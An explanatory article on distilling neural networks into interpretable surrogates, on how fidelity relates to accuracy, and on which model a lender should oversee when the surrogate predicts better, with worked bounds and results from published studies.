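# When an interpretable surrogate outperforms the model it was distilled from: which one should be overseen

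## The models involved and what it means to oversee one

Model distillation means training one machine-learning model to imitate another. The original is usually large and hard to interpret, such as a neural network, and the imitation is usually smaller. If the imitation belongs to a class of models that a person can follow from input to output, it is called an interpretable surrogate. A surrogate usually predicts somewhat worse than the original, but occasionally it predicts better, and the people responsible for the original then have to decide which of the two to examine.

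A lender might use a neural network to estimate each loan applicant's probability of default from their income, savings and payment history, and decline anyone above a threshold. Nobody on the staff can follow the network's arithmetic, so the analysts distil it into a short decision tree, which they plan to show the risk committee as a summary of how the network behaves. They then test both models on loans that have ended, and the tree predicts defaults more accurately. The lender still uses the network to decide applications, and the two models give different results for some applicants. The committee has to decide whether to keep overseeing the network, replace it with the tree and oversee that, or run both.

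In this example, the network is the original model, or the teacher when its role in training matters. The tree is the student, and also the surrogate because people can read it. The model in service is whichever one makes the decisions, which is currently the network.

### How distillation works

Distillation begins with analysts running the teacher on a collection of cases. Because the teacher supplies the answers, the analysts don't need to know the true outcomes, so they can use far more cases than they could for ordinary training, including invented ones. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes an algorithm called TREPAN that generates such cases. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm divides its training data into smaller and smaller groups, so it chooses the lower splits using very few examples. TREPAN generates artificial cases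 that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, gets the network's answer for each, and considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a split. It always extends the tree at the node where the share of cases that arrive there, multiplied by the rate at which the tree and the network disagree on them, is largest. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the trees had at most 15 internal nodes. A weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature's value separately, so it may query the network about combinations that no real applicant has.

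Banks often have real cases without outcomes. In *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022) studied the share of a debt that a bank loses when a customer defaults, using data from their employer, the French banking group BPCE. This share is known only for defaulted contracts. The bank had 890,000 of them, and 5.8 million contracts of solvent customers. The team trained a neural network on the defaulted contracts, used it to estimate the share for the others, and added some of these estimates to the training data for a decision tree.

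The teacher's answers can take two forms. A hard label records only the class, "default" or "repay", and treats an applicant with a default probability of 0.51 exactly like one with 0.97. A soft target keeps the probability. Neural networks commonly compute class probabilities from internal scores zᵢ by the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the teacher's less favoured classes carry more weight in the student's training. The student may also see the true labels. Biehler and colleagues give the usual combined loss as

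α · H(teacher's probabilities, student's) + (1 − α) · H(true labels, student's),

where H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another, and α sets the balance. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who popularised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), recommended a small weight on the true labels. A small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly, and they found that it helps if its departures lean towards the correct answer.

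The last step is to fit the student. Write f for the teacher, G for the class of readable models and g for a candidate from that class. The analysts look for the g that minimises

average of L(f(x), g(x)) over the cases x + λ · C(g).

L is the loss for departing from the teacher, C measures complexity, for instance by counting leaves or rules, and λ sets the weight on complexity. If C counts leaves, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the average loss by more than λ. Some algorithms, such as TREPAN, limit the model's size instead. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proposes a formal definition for classifiers in which the quantity to minimise is the probability that g(x) differs from f(x), which is the disagreement rate between the two models. This objective does not include true outcomes, so unless the analysts add them, the student is trained only to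 match the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes.

### The readable models

Researchers have no agreed definition of an interpretable model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report general agreement only that a few families are comprehensible while they stay small. Four of these families matter here:

- A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the inputs, ending in leaves that hold the predictions.
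- A rule list is an ordered series of if–then statements, and the first one that fits a case gives the prediction.
- An additive model computes a separate contribution from each input and sums them, as in the points systems that hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of dying.
- A symbolic formula is an explicit equation that links inputs to output through operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms.

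An example from lending shows what an overseer can learn by reading such a model. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues list five rules they extracted from a neural network for a large financial institution in the Benelux countries. The data had 3,123 observations with 33 inputs each, and the rules use seven of those inputs. One rule classifies an applicant as bad if the savings account holds €12.40 or less and the applicant belongs to a particular economic sector. Another does so if the savings are within the same limit, the loan is for cash, its term is over 12 months, and the applicant has been a customer for three years or less. Applicants who match none of the five rules are classified as good. Since all five include the savings limit, an applicant with €13 in the account is classified as good regardless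 of the other inputs. A credit officer can notice that in a minute and ask whether it makes sense.

The same work gives a reason to be cautious about C(g) in the objective. The five rules fill 192 columns when written out as a full decision table. Merging columns and reordering the conditions reduced the table to 14 columns without changing any applicant's decision. A count of leaves or rules therefore depends partly on how the model is written down, and it is only a proxy for how easily a person can follow the model.

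### Explanation and replacement

Distillation grew out of compression, which replaces a collection of models with a single one. In 1996 Leo Breiman and Nong Shang used the outputs of many trees to grow one tree, which they hoped would predict better than a tree grown in the ordinary way. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained one neural network to do the work of many models. They wanted a model that took less computation to run, and once they had it, the collection was no longer needed. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the extraction of rules from neural networks to a different problem. In 1988 Stephen Gallant built expert systems that stored their knowledge in a neural network, and he needed a way to explain their inferences. The field expanded during the 1990s, and by then researchers had two different aims, often without saying which they were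 pursuing.

Zhou's article separates them. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, people want to understand a network that will stay in use, and the surrogate is an explanation. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, they want an accurate model that they can read, and the network is a tool for obtaining it. The surrogate is then a replacement. The two jobs call for different measures:

fidelity = 1 − P[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

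accuracy = 1 − P[g(x) ≠ h(x)]

Here h(x) is the true outcome. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's predictions match the original model's, whether or not either is right, and accuracy measures how closely a model's predictions match the true outcomes. On a data set of 303 heart-disease patients, Craven and Shavlik's extracted tree agreed with its network on 94.1 per cent of test cases. The tree was correct on 81.8 per cent and the network on 84.5 per cent. A cardiologist would look at the fidelity figure to judge how well the tree describes the network's behaviour, and would compare the two accuracy figures when considering whether to use the tree on patients.

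High fidelity does not guarantee good performance at the task, even where the original performs well. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) describes decision trees that Bewley and colleagues had trained to copy car-driving programs. The largest trees reproduced the originals with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy on unseen data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In driving, one wrong action puts the car in a position that the original would never have reached, and errors accumulate from there. Loan decisions depend less on one another, but fidelity and task performance are still only weak evidence of each other.

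Bewley holds that researchers must choose one job for a surrogate, either explaining the model or replacing it, and optimise for that job, because no coherent halfway point exists. He compares an explanatory surrogate to a scientific instrument, which nobody would use in place of the thing it measures. By contrast, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits into a tree and then used the tree as their model. The tree reached 96.76 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.45 per cent for the best such tree trained on the true labels alone and 99.21 per cent for the network. They accepted lower accuracy than the network's to get decisions they could explain.

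The lender's position is awkward because its analysts built the tree to explain the network and then found that it would make a good replacement. The tree's higher accuracy is the main reason to use it in place of the network, but it doesn't make the tree a better explanation. Zhou regards higher accuracy as undesirable when the goal is explanation, since rules that outperform the network cannot explain how the network works.

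### Four tasks of oversight

Overseeing a model means keeping the decisions that depend on it within stated requirements and being able to act when they fall outside them. This involves four tasks: approving the model before use, monitoring it in use, explaining individual decisions, and correcting or withdrawing the model. These tasks require different knowledge, and a model may be easy to approve but hard to correct.

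Approval usually involves an audit, in which an auditor checks the model against the requirements at a given time. The auditor needs to know what data went into the model, how often it errs on cases outside its training data, whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups of applicants, and what it does with unusual inputs. The European Banking Authority, as Biehler and colleagues report, asks banks to understand their models' methods, assumptions and limitations as well as their outputs. How much an auditor can establish depends partly on access. An auditor who has the full model can inspect its structure; Mues and colleagues point out that a decision table lets an expert check for cases that no rule covers and for rules that contradict each other. An auditor who can only submit cases and see the answers learns only about those cases. A distilled model has a longer history to examine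 than one trained directly, because its behaviour depends on the teacher and on the cases the teacher labelled. An auditor may also ask which other models would have done about as well, which statisticians call the Rashomon set.

Monitoring requires a record of the deployed model's inputs and outputs, and eventually of what happened. Monitors mainly watch for distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it now receives. Biehler and colleagues built their card fraud model from only five months of transactions because fraudsters change their techniques. Outcomes can be slow to arrive. For their model of losses on defaulted accounts, the team kept only recoveries that had closed or that the bank had followed for longer than the 54-month maximum, so a monitor who waited for final losses would be judging a model by decisions several years old. Some outcomes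 never arrive, because a rejected applicant has no chance to repay or default. Monitors therefore rely in the meantime on indirect signs, such as a change in the mix of applicants or in the proportion declined.

When a declined applicant asks why, the lender has to know which of that person's details moved the output, and preferably what change in them would have reversed it. The model's average accuracy doesn't show this. If the model is unreadable, analysts sometimes fit a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original only for cases close to the one in question. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) notes that this allows a closer imitation than one simple model of the whole, but that the explanation can change with the analyst's definition of "close". Explaining one decision can also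 be difficult with a readable model, though less so. Frosst and Hinton's tree sends each case down every branch with some probability. If the prediction comes from the single most probable leaf, the reason is the short list of tests on the way there. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but the reason then involved every test in the tree, so they used the most probable leaf.

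To correct a model, the overseer must know where a fault comes from and what else repairing it will change. An analyst who moves a threshold in a small decision tree can list the past applicants whose results would now be different. The usual repair for a network is further training, which may change outputs anywhere, so the tests done before approval must be repeated. Withdrawing a model requires a fallback that can take over its decisions at once. Which models can serve as that fallback depends partly on the computer systems that must run them. Biehler and colleagues describe banking systems that can run only simple rules because they are so old or must respond so quickly, and a bank has a split second to accept or refuse an online card payment.

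## Why a more accurate surrogate must disagree with the original

If the lender's tree predicts defaults better than the network, the two models must disagree on some applicants, because models that agreed on every case would make the same mistakes. The size of the tree's advantage sets a minimum on how often they disagree, which limits what anyone can learn about the network by reading the tree.

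### Yes-or-no decisions

As before, f(x) is the original's output on case x, g(x) is the surrogate's output, and h(x) is the true outcome. Here, each is either "default" or "repay". The disagreement rate is one minus fidelity, and all the shares below are fractions of the same set of cases.

Let a be the share of cases on which only the surrogate is right, b the share on which only the original is right, c the share on which both are wrong, and d the share on which both are right. The original's error rate is then a + c and the surrogate's is b + c, so

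accuracy gain = (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b.

With only two possible outputs, two models that are both right have given the same output, and so have two models that are both wrong. They differ only where exactly one of them is right:

disagreement rate = a + b.

Since b cannot be negative, the accuracy gain cannot exceed the disagreement rate, and the two are equal only if the surrogate is right wherever the original is right. With more than two classes, the models can also give different wrong answers. This adds to the disagreement rate but not to the gain, so the limit still holds.

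Suppose the lender runs both models on 1,000 past applications with known outcomes. The network errs on 150, the tree errs on 130, and they disagree on 60. Counted in applications, a + b = 60 and a − b = 20, so only the tree is right on a = 40 and only the network is right on b = 20. The tree shares the network's other 110 errors, and both models are right on the remaining 830 applications.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
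|---|---|---|
| Tree right | 830 | 40 |
| Tree wrong | 20 | 110 |

The same arithmetic applies when engineers compare a new version of a deployed model with the old one. *Launch and Iterate* describes the changes as wins and losses, and calls those that cancel out "unnecessary churn". If the lender replaced the network with the tree, it would have 40 wins and 20 losses, so 60 decisions would change for a net gain of 20 correct ones.

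The lender could not have learned this from the two accuracy figures alone. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers with 90 and 91 per cent accuracy. They disagree on 1 per cent of cases if the second only corrects some of the first one's errors, and on 19 per cent if they have no errors in common. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also shows. For the lender's models, the limits on disagreement are 2 and 28 per cent, so the tree's fidelity could have been between 72 and 98 per cent.

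Fidelity is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires no outcomes. The lender can run both models on this week's applicants and count the disagreements years before the last of the loans ends. If the models disagree on 6 per cent of applicants, the tree's error rate is within six percentage points of the network's, but the count doesn't show which model is better. An analyst who reports 99 per cent fidelity and a three-point accuracy gain on the same cases has made a mistake, because the gain can be at most one point.

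### Perfect fidelity rules out better performance

If fidelity is 100 per cent, a and b are both zero and the surrogate is no more accurate than the network. Zhou reaches this result by considering a single case that the network gets wrong. Rules extracted from the network can either repeat the mistake, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. He and his colleagues had already encountered this problem with an extraction algorithm that produced high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and the reverse under another. Pushing a more accurate set of rules to perfect fidelity would reduce its accuracy to the network's level.

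As the tree's accuracy advantage over the network grows, so does the minimum number of cases on which it disagrees with the network and therefore misdescribes it. A tree that made 100 errors on the lender's applications would have to disagree with the network on at least 50 of them, and a tree that made only 50 errors would have to disagree on at least 100. These are only minimums, and a less accurate tree may disagree with the network more often than a more accurate one does.

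The tree disagrees with the network more often when the network is wrong. It reproduces 830 of the network's 850 correct decisions, or 98 per cent, but only 110 of its 150 mistakes, or 73 per cent. A similar imbalance appears whenever a surrogate outperforms an original that is right more than half the time. The surrogate's fidelity is 1 − a/(a + c) on the original's mistakes and 1 − b/(b + d) on its correct decisions. The first is lower because a is larger than b while a + c is smaller than b + d. An auditor who studied the tree to find the network's faults would miss 40 of them and find 20 that the network doesn't have. For this reason Bewley calls better generalisation "an actively bad result" in a surrogate meant for explanation.

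Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws a stronger conclusion. She argues that a readable model with perfect fidelity would make the original unnecessary, so any explanation of a model still worth keeping must be wrong somewhere. If the readable model agrees with the original on 90 per cent of cases, she argues, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and people can trust neither the explanation nor the original. Her argument about perfect fidelity is sound for outputs. Her claim about trust is too strong if the overseer can run both models, since anyone explaining a decision can check whether the tree and the network agree on that applicant and set the tree aside if they don't. Agreement does not establish that the network reached its answer for the same reasons as the tree. The check also does little for an auditor who is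 reading the tree to predict the network's decisions on future applicants.

### Where the disagreements fall

Fidelity is an average over cases, and it can vary greatly between groups. Suppose that 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have been customers for less than a year, and that all 60 disagreements fall among them. The models then agree on 40 of these 100 applicants and on all of the other 900:

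0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 100% = 94%.

If the committee used the tree to predict how the network treats new customers, it would be wrong more often than right, so it would do better to assume the opposite of whatever the tree predicts. The tree's whole accuracy advantage also comes from this group, where it makes 20 fewer errors per 100 applicants than the network. For the remaining 900 applicants, the tree and the network make the same predictions, so they are equally accurate.

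Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a milder form of the same effect in an experiment with local surrogates, the simple models that analysts fit around a single case. He trained a neural network on artificial two-dimensional data and picked 50 points where it gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each point he scattered 3,000 random cases and fitted a logistic model to the network's outputs, then measured the squared difference between the two models' probabilities on 4,500 further cases. The difference averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 within 0.3 of the point being explained. With his scatter, only about 4 per cent of cases land that close, so they hardly affect the overall average. Points on the network's decision boundary are probably harder to imitate than most, but for a lender, the applicants near the threshold are the ones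 whose results could most easily have gone the other way.

The lender should also measure fidelity on real applications and report it separately for each group that the committee cares about. Algorithms such as TREPAN query the network about invented cases, but agreement on such cases is weak evidence of agreement on applicants, because invented cases can be unrealistic. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features of real census records, about 73 per cent of the results were physically impossible, with negative ages or negative capital gains, for example. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

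### Numerical predictions

Some models predict a quantity, such as the share of a debt that a bank will lose, and counting exact matches is then of little use. The usual measure of distance between two sets of predictions is the root-mean-square difference,

‖f − g‖ = √(average of (f(x) − g(x))²).

The original's error is ‖f − h‖ and the surrogate's is ‖g − h‖. These distances obey the triangle inequality, by which no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. If the original, the surrogate and the truth are the three corners, then

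‖f − h‖ − ‖g − h‖ ≤ ‖f − g‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖ + ‖g − h‖.

The left-hand side is the surrogate's accuracy gain, so the gain cannot exceed the distance between the two models, just as with yes-or-no decisions. If a bank's network has a root-mean-square error of 0.20 and its surrogate has an error of 0.17, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions must be at least 0.03. The square roots are necessary because the gain can exceed the disagreement when both are measured by mean squared error, which many researchers report instead.

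A more accurate surrogate must disagree with the original, but disagreement alone is not enough to tell which model is better, as an example in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows. Let u, z and v be three independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student is a linear model without access to v, so the closest it can come to the teacher is 2u + z, and the mean squared difference between them is 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, the student is less accurate, with a mean squared error of 4.25 compared with the teacher's 3.25. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the student is more accurate, with an error of 8.25 compared with the teacher's 11.25. The inputs and both models' predictions are identical in the two situations, so an analyst could not tell which one applied from any number of unlabelled cases.

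### When disagreement is an improvement

A surrogate departs from its teacher wherever its class of models is too simple to follow. What it leaves out may be the teacher's error or something true that the teacher has learned. For a linear surrogate fitted by least squares, Li and Cai give an exact formula for the balance. Write the teacher as f = h + e, where e is its error. Least squares splits any function into a part P that a linear model can represent and a remainder Q that it cannot, and the surrogate keeps only the first part, g = Ph + Pe. The mean squared errors are then

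surrogate: ‖Qh‖² + ‖Pe‖²

teacher: ‖Qe‖² + ‖Pe‖².

Both models share the part of the teacher's error that a linear model can represent. The surrogate also misses the nonlinear part of the truth, while the teacher also has nonlinear error. The surrogate is therefore more accurate when ‖Qe‖² is greater than ‖Qh‖², that is, when simplification removes more error than truth. This is more likely when the teacher is a network that has fitted a lot of noise in a nearly linear problem. If the network's main error is linear, such as giving too much weight to income, the surrogate will inherit it in full.

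Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already proved a result for the favourable case in which the student's class contains the truth. They wanted to explain why GPT-4, trained on labels from the much smaller GPT-2, had outperformed GPT-2. Their theorem requires a convex class, which means that the average of any two models in the class also belongs to it. Under these conditions the student that best fits the teacher satisfies

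‖g − h‖² ≤ ‖f − h‖² − ‖f − g‖².

The student's mean squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the mean squared disagreement between them. This is because the student is the point in its class nearest to the teacher, so the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including the cross-entropy used for classification.

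Readable surrogates often fail to meet these conditions. Linear and additive models form convex classes, but trees with a fixed maximum number of leaves do not, because the average of two such trees may need more leaves than the limit. Assuming that a short formula or a points system can express the truth about who repays a loan is also a strong assumption. Charikar and colleagues allow for a class that comes close to the truth without containing it by adding an error term that grows with the distance between the two. The theorem therefore gives a lender reason to expect gains in problems with a simple underlying structure, but does not guarantee them.

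A surrogate can be more accurate than its source because the detail it loses may be wrong. Li and Cai's formula gives the exact conditions under which a linear surrogate is closer to the truth than its source. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) instead takes it as an axiom that a surrogate always has strictly less fidelity than the model used to generate it, where "fidelity" means closeness to the real system, not agreement with another model. Its reason is that a surrogate learns from a limited number of inputs and outputs, and so loses physical detail that the source model contains. This is reasonable for engineering simulations, where the source model embodies known physics and the surrogate exists to save computing time, but it doesn't hold in general.

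Disagreeing with the teacher can make a student more or less accurate, so fidelity should be an unreliable guide to accuracy, and experiments on distillation support this. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between the performance of distilled language models and their agreement with their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) finds that the relation depends on which model is more accurate. Closer imitation made the student more accurate when the teacher was a large ensemble that remained much more accurate than the student, but when the two had the same architecture, the student failed to match the teacher and generalised better than it.

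### Eshbaugh's experiments

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined the relation for readable surrogates. He trained three models on each data set: a neural network, a linear model fitted to the true outcomes, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. The two linear models belong to the same class, so a comparison between them shows what difference it makes to learn from the network and not from the data. He measured fidelity with what he calls the linearity score,

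λ = 1 − average of (f(x) − g(x))² / variance of f(x).

This score is R² computed with the network's outputs in place of the true outcomes. A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network exactly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. To measure accuracy, Eshbaugh used the ordinary R² against the true outcomes.

The first test used an artificial curve, y = x · sin(x) plus noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while both linear models scored about −0.01. The measure λ was also about −0.01, as it should be for a curve that no straight line fits.

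The second data set contained medical insurance costs, and the network had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The surrogate had high fidelity to the network (λ = 0.92), but its R² against the true costs was only 0.67, lower than both the network's 0.87 and the 0.78 of the linear model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over a linear model came from the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate did not capture.

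That explains why the surrogate is worse than the network, but not why it is so much worse than the other linear model. By Li and Cai's formula, the gap between the two linear models, 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance in costs, should equal the linear part of the network's error. The network's entire error is only 0.13. If all the figures came from the same cases and both linear fits were exact, a simple linear correction would therefore raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. More likely, the fitting procedure or the choice of test cases accounts for part of the gap. The result still shows that a λ of 0.92 does not guarantee accuracy, but a loss of 0.11 is probably not typical when a linear model learns from a network instead of from the data.

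The third experiment is closer to the lender's situation, because in one part of it the surrogate is more accurate than the original model. Eshbaugh trained a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the data by income. He tested the models within that range and on the tenths with the lowest and highest incomes, which amounts to a distribution shift.

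| Test cases | Fidelity (λ) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. Between the middle range and the highest incomes, fidelity hardly changed, but the network's error rose by 79 per cent and the surrogate's by 17 per cent. The surrogate went from clearly worse than the network to somewhat better. A monitor who tracked only the agreement between the two models would have had no warning that the network had become much less accurate or that the surrogate was now the better model. Among the lowest incomes, fidelity fell sharply while the network's error hardly changed, so a monitor who treated the fall in λ as a sign of a failing network would have raised a false alarm.

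The reversal was possible because the surrogate imitated the network fairly loosely. A λ of 0.65 leaves 35 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained, and by the triangle inequality a surrogate that tracked the network almost exactly would have had almost the same error in every income range. The size of the reversal is also uncertain. Eshbaugh gives the network's error at high incomes as 0.927 ± 0.069, and the surrogate's advantage there is 0.086. The uncertainty is therefore nearly as large as the advantage, and this comparison does not establish whether the advantage is statistically significant.

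*Faithful to What?* is a single-author paper that uses small networks and only two real data sets. All of its surrogates are linear, and a tree or an additive model could have matched the networks' nonlinear behaviour more closely. The limits on gain and disagreement hold for any pair of models, but the paper has too few results to show how often an interpretable surrogate outperforms the original when the population changes.

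## Cases in which surrogates and students match or beat their teachers

Researchers have reported improvements from distillation since the 1990s, but they do not all mean the same thing by an improvement. If the lender's analysts say that their distilled tree "performs better", they could be making any of three claims:

- **It beats its teacher.** The tree makes fewer errors than the network on new applicants of the same kind.
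- **It beats its own class.** The tree makes fewer errors than a tree of the same size trained directly on loan outcomes, though it may still be worse than the network.
- **It beats its teacher only under distribution shift.** The network is better on applicants like those in its training data, and the tree is better on a different population.

A student can outperform its teacher and still do worse than the same model trained directly on the true labels. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In one experiment, the teacher was a small network with an error rate of 30.05 per cent, and the student, a much larger network of another design, had an error rate of 24.93 per cent. When they trained the same large network on the true labels, its error rate was only 17.69 per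 cent. A lender whose tree outperforms the network should therefore also train a tree directly on the outcomes, because that tree might be better still.

### Students that beat their own class

In most of the evidence on readable students, the student is more accurate than the same kind of model trained on the labels, but less accurate than its teacher. Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree is one example. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) found the same pattern with ordinary decision trees on handwritten digits (MNIST) and positions in the board game Connect-4. They trained each tree to predict the scores zᵢ that the network feeds into its softmax function, then converted the tree's predicted scores into a class.

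| Data, at tree depth 10 | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.50% | 86.55% | 99.25% |
| Connect-4 | 70.44% | 73.42% | 86.62% |

Liu and colleagues report that distilled trees improved on ordinary trees by about 1 to 5 per cent. They grew the ordinary trees with two different rules for choosing splits. Compared with the better rule, distillation gained 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points at depths 6 to 10. Without a depth limit, the gain shrank to 0.9 points on MNIST and 1.5 on Connect-4. The distilled trees never came close to matching their teachers.

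Even these gains may depend on details of the set-up. Biehler and colleagues tried the same technique on the same two data sets with their own teachers. At depth 10, their distilled tree scored 84.25 per cent on MNIST, below the ordinary tree's 84.68 per cent. On Connect-4, the distilled tree scored less than half a percentage point higher than the ordinary tree.

The gain was much larger on their card fraud data. They scored each model with a figure that combines the share of its alerts that are real frauds with the share of the stolen money that it catches. Trees of depths 4 to 10 scored between 0.250 and 0.301 when trained on the labels and between 0.404 and 0.408 when trained on the teacher's probabilities, almost matching the teacher's 0.412. However, only 0.07 per cent of the transactions were frauds, and ordinary trees often do badly on such unbalanced data. When the team added fraud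 cases to the training data to raise their share to 0.2 per cent, the tree of depth 4 scored 0.398 without a teacher. Rebalancing helped the deeper trees less, and the tree of depth 10 scored only 0.263. The distilled trees hardly improved with depth, so a bank that wanted a readable model would choose a shallow one, and it could get nearly all the gain by rebalancing the data instead of distilling.

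An early medical application came closer to claiming that the student beat its teacher. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, proposed distilling deep networks so that clinicians could interpret the results. Che, Purushotham and Liu, in *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, then applied a method they call mimic learning to children in intensive care with acute lung injury. The students were gradient boosting trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and they predicted deaths and the number of days without a ventilator. The team reports that the method outperformed existing approaches to both tasks. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, makes the weaker claim that the boosted trees maintained the deep models' performance. It is also debatable whether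 these students count as readable. Liu and colleagues argue that boosted trees lack transparency because people need further tools to interpret them, such as plots of the average effect of each input.

### Students that beat their teachers

The clearest wins over a teacher come from students that nobody can read. In their main experiments, Furlanello and colleagues gave the student exactly the same design as the teacher, started it from new random weights and trained it on the teacher's outputs. With identical designs, beating the teacher and beating one's own class are the same thing. On CIFAR-100, all four of their students in one family of networks, called DenseNets, had lower error rates than their teachers:

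| DenseNet | Teacher's error | Student's error | Second student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.61% |
| 90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.62% |
| 80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.26% |
| 80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.13% |

The second student had the same teacher and differed only in its random starting point. For the smallest network, this cut the gain from 1.30 points to 0.64. On CIFAR-10, an easier ten-class dataset, three of the eight students were slightly worse than their teachers. Language models also improved, but only when the training signal included the true next words as well as the teacher's predictions.

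Matin, Allen and colleagues (2025) report a more recent example from chemistry in *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning inter-atomic potentials*. They trained networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, using about 6,000 quantum-mechanical calculations for aluminium. For each student, they also trained a control network of the same design without the teacher's outputs. The students predicted forces more accurately than the controls, though their energy predictions were only minimally better, and some students surpassed the teacher. Most claims about surrogates lack such a control, which distinguishes between what the student gained from its teacher and what any model of its design would have learned from the data.

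None of these studies clearly shows a readable student beating a well-trained teacher on data of the same kind. A broader comparison suggests that the complex model usually performs slightly better. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four types of complex model, including neural networks and random forests, on 13 real data sets. For the classification tasks, they measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

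| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Complex models | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Additive model built from explanations of the complex models | 0.895 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |

The additive model in the second row was trained directly on the outcomes, without a teacher. The one in the third row adds up the effects that SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction into contributions from each input, assigned to the inputs of the complex models. This makes it a kind of surrogate, though Selbæk and Hammer built it to measure the quality of the explanations rather than to imitate the models as closely as possible. It did no better than the model in the second row. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining lead of the complex models to interactions, cases where the effect of one input depends on another, which an additive model cannot represent.

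These are averages, so an additive model may still have won on some of the data sets. The sample is also less useful to a lender than it could have been, because it excludes a credit data set in which most columns had only two values. The complex models lead by 0.017, a gap small enough that a lender might accept it in exchange for a readable model.

### Students that win only after a shift

Readable students have beaten their teachers on cases unlike the training data, as Eshbaugh's linear surrogate did on house prices in expensive areas of California. The best-known example is a cosmology formula from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used a simulation with 215,854 halos (clumps of dark matter) to predict δ, the excess density of matter at each halo, from the surrounding halos.

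Their teacher was a graph network. It computes a set of numbers, called a message, for each pair of neighbouring halos, adds up the messages that a halo receives, and predicts δ from the total. During training they penalised large messages, and the trained network ended up using only one informative number per message. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for short equations that fit a set of data, on the messages and on the final step separately. Joining the two equations gave

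δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ · dᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Mᵢ is the halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. A physicist can see from the formula that heavy and nearby neighbours contribute most.

To test how the formula coped with unfamiliar cases, they removed the 20 per cent of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. It produced a formula of the same form. The average absolute errors were:

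| | Training halos | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

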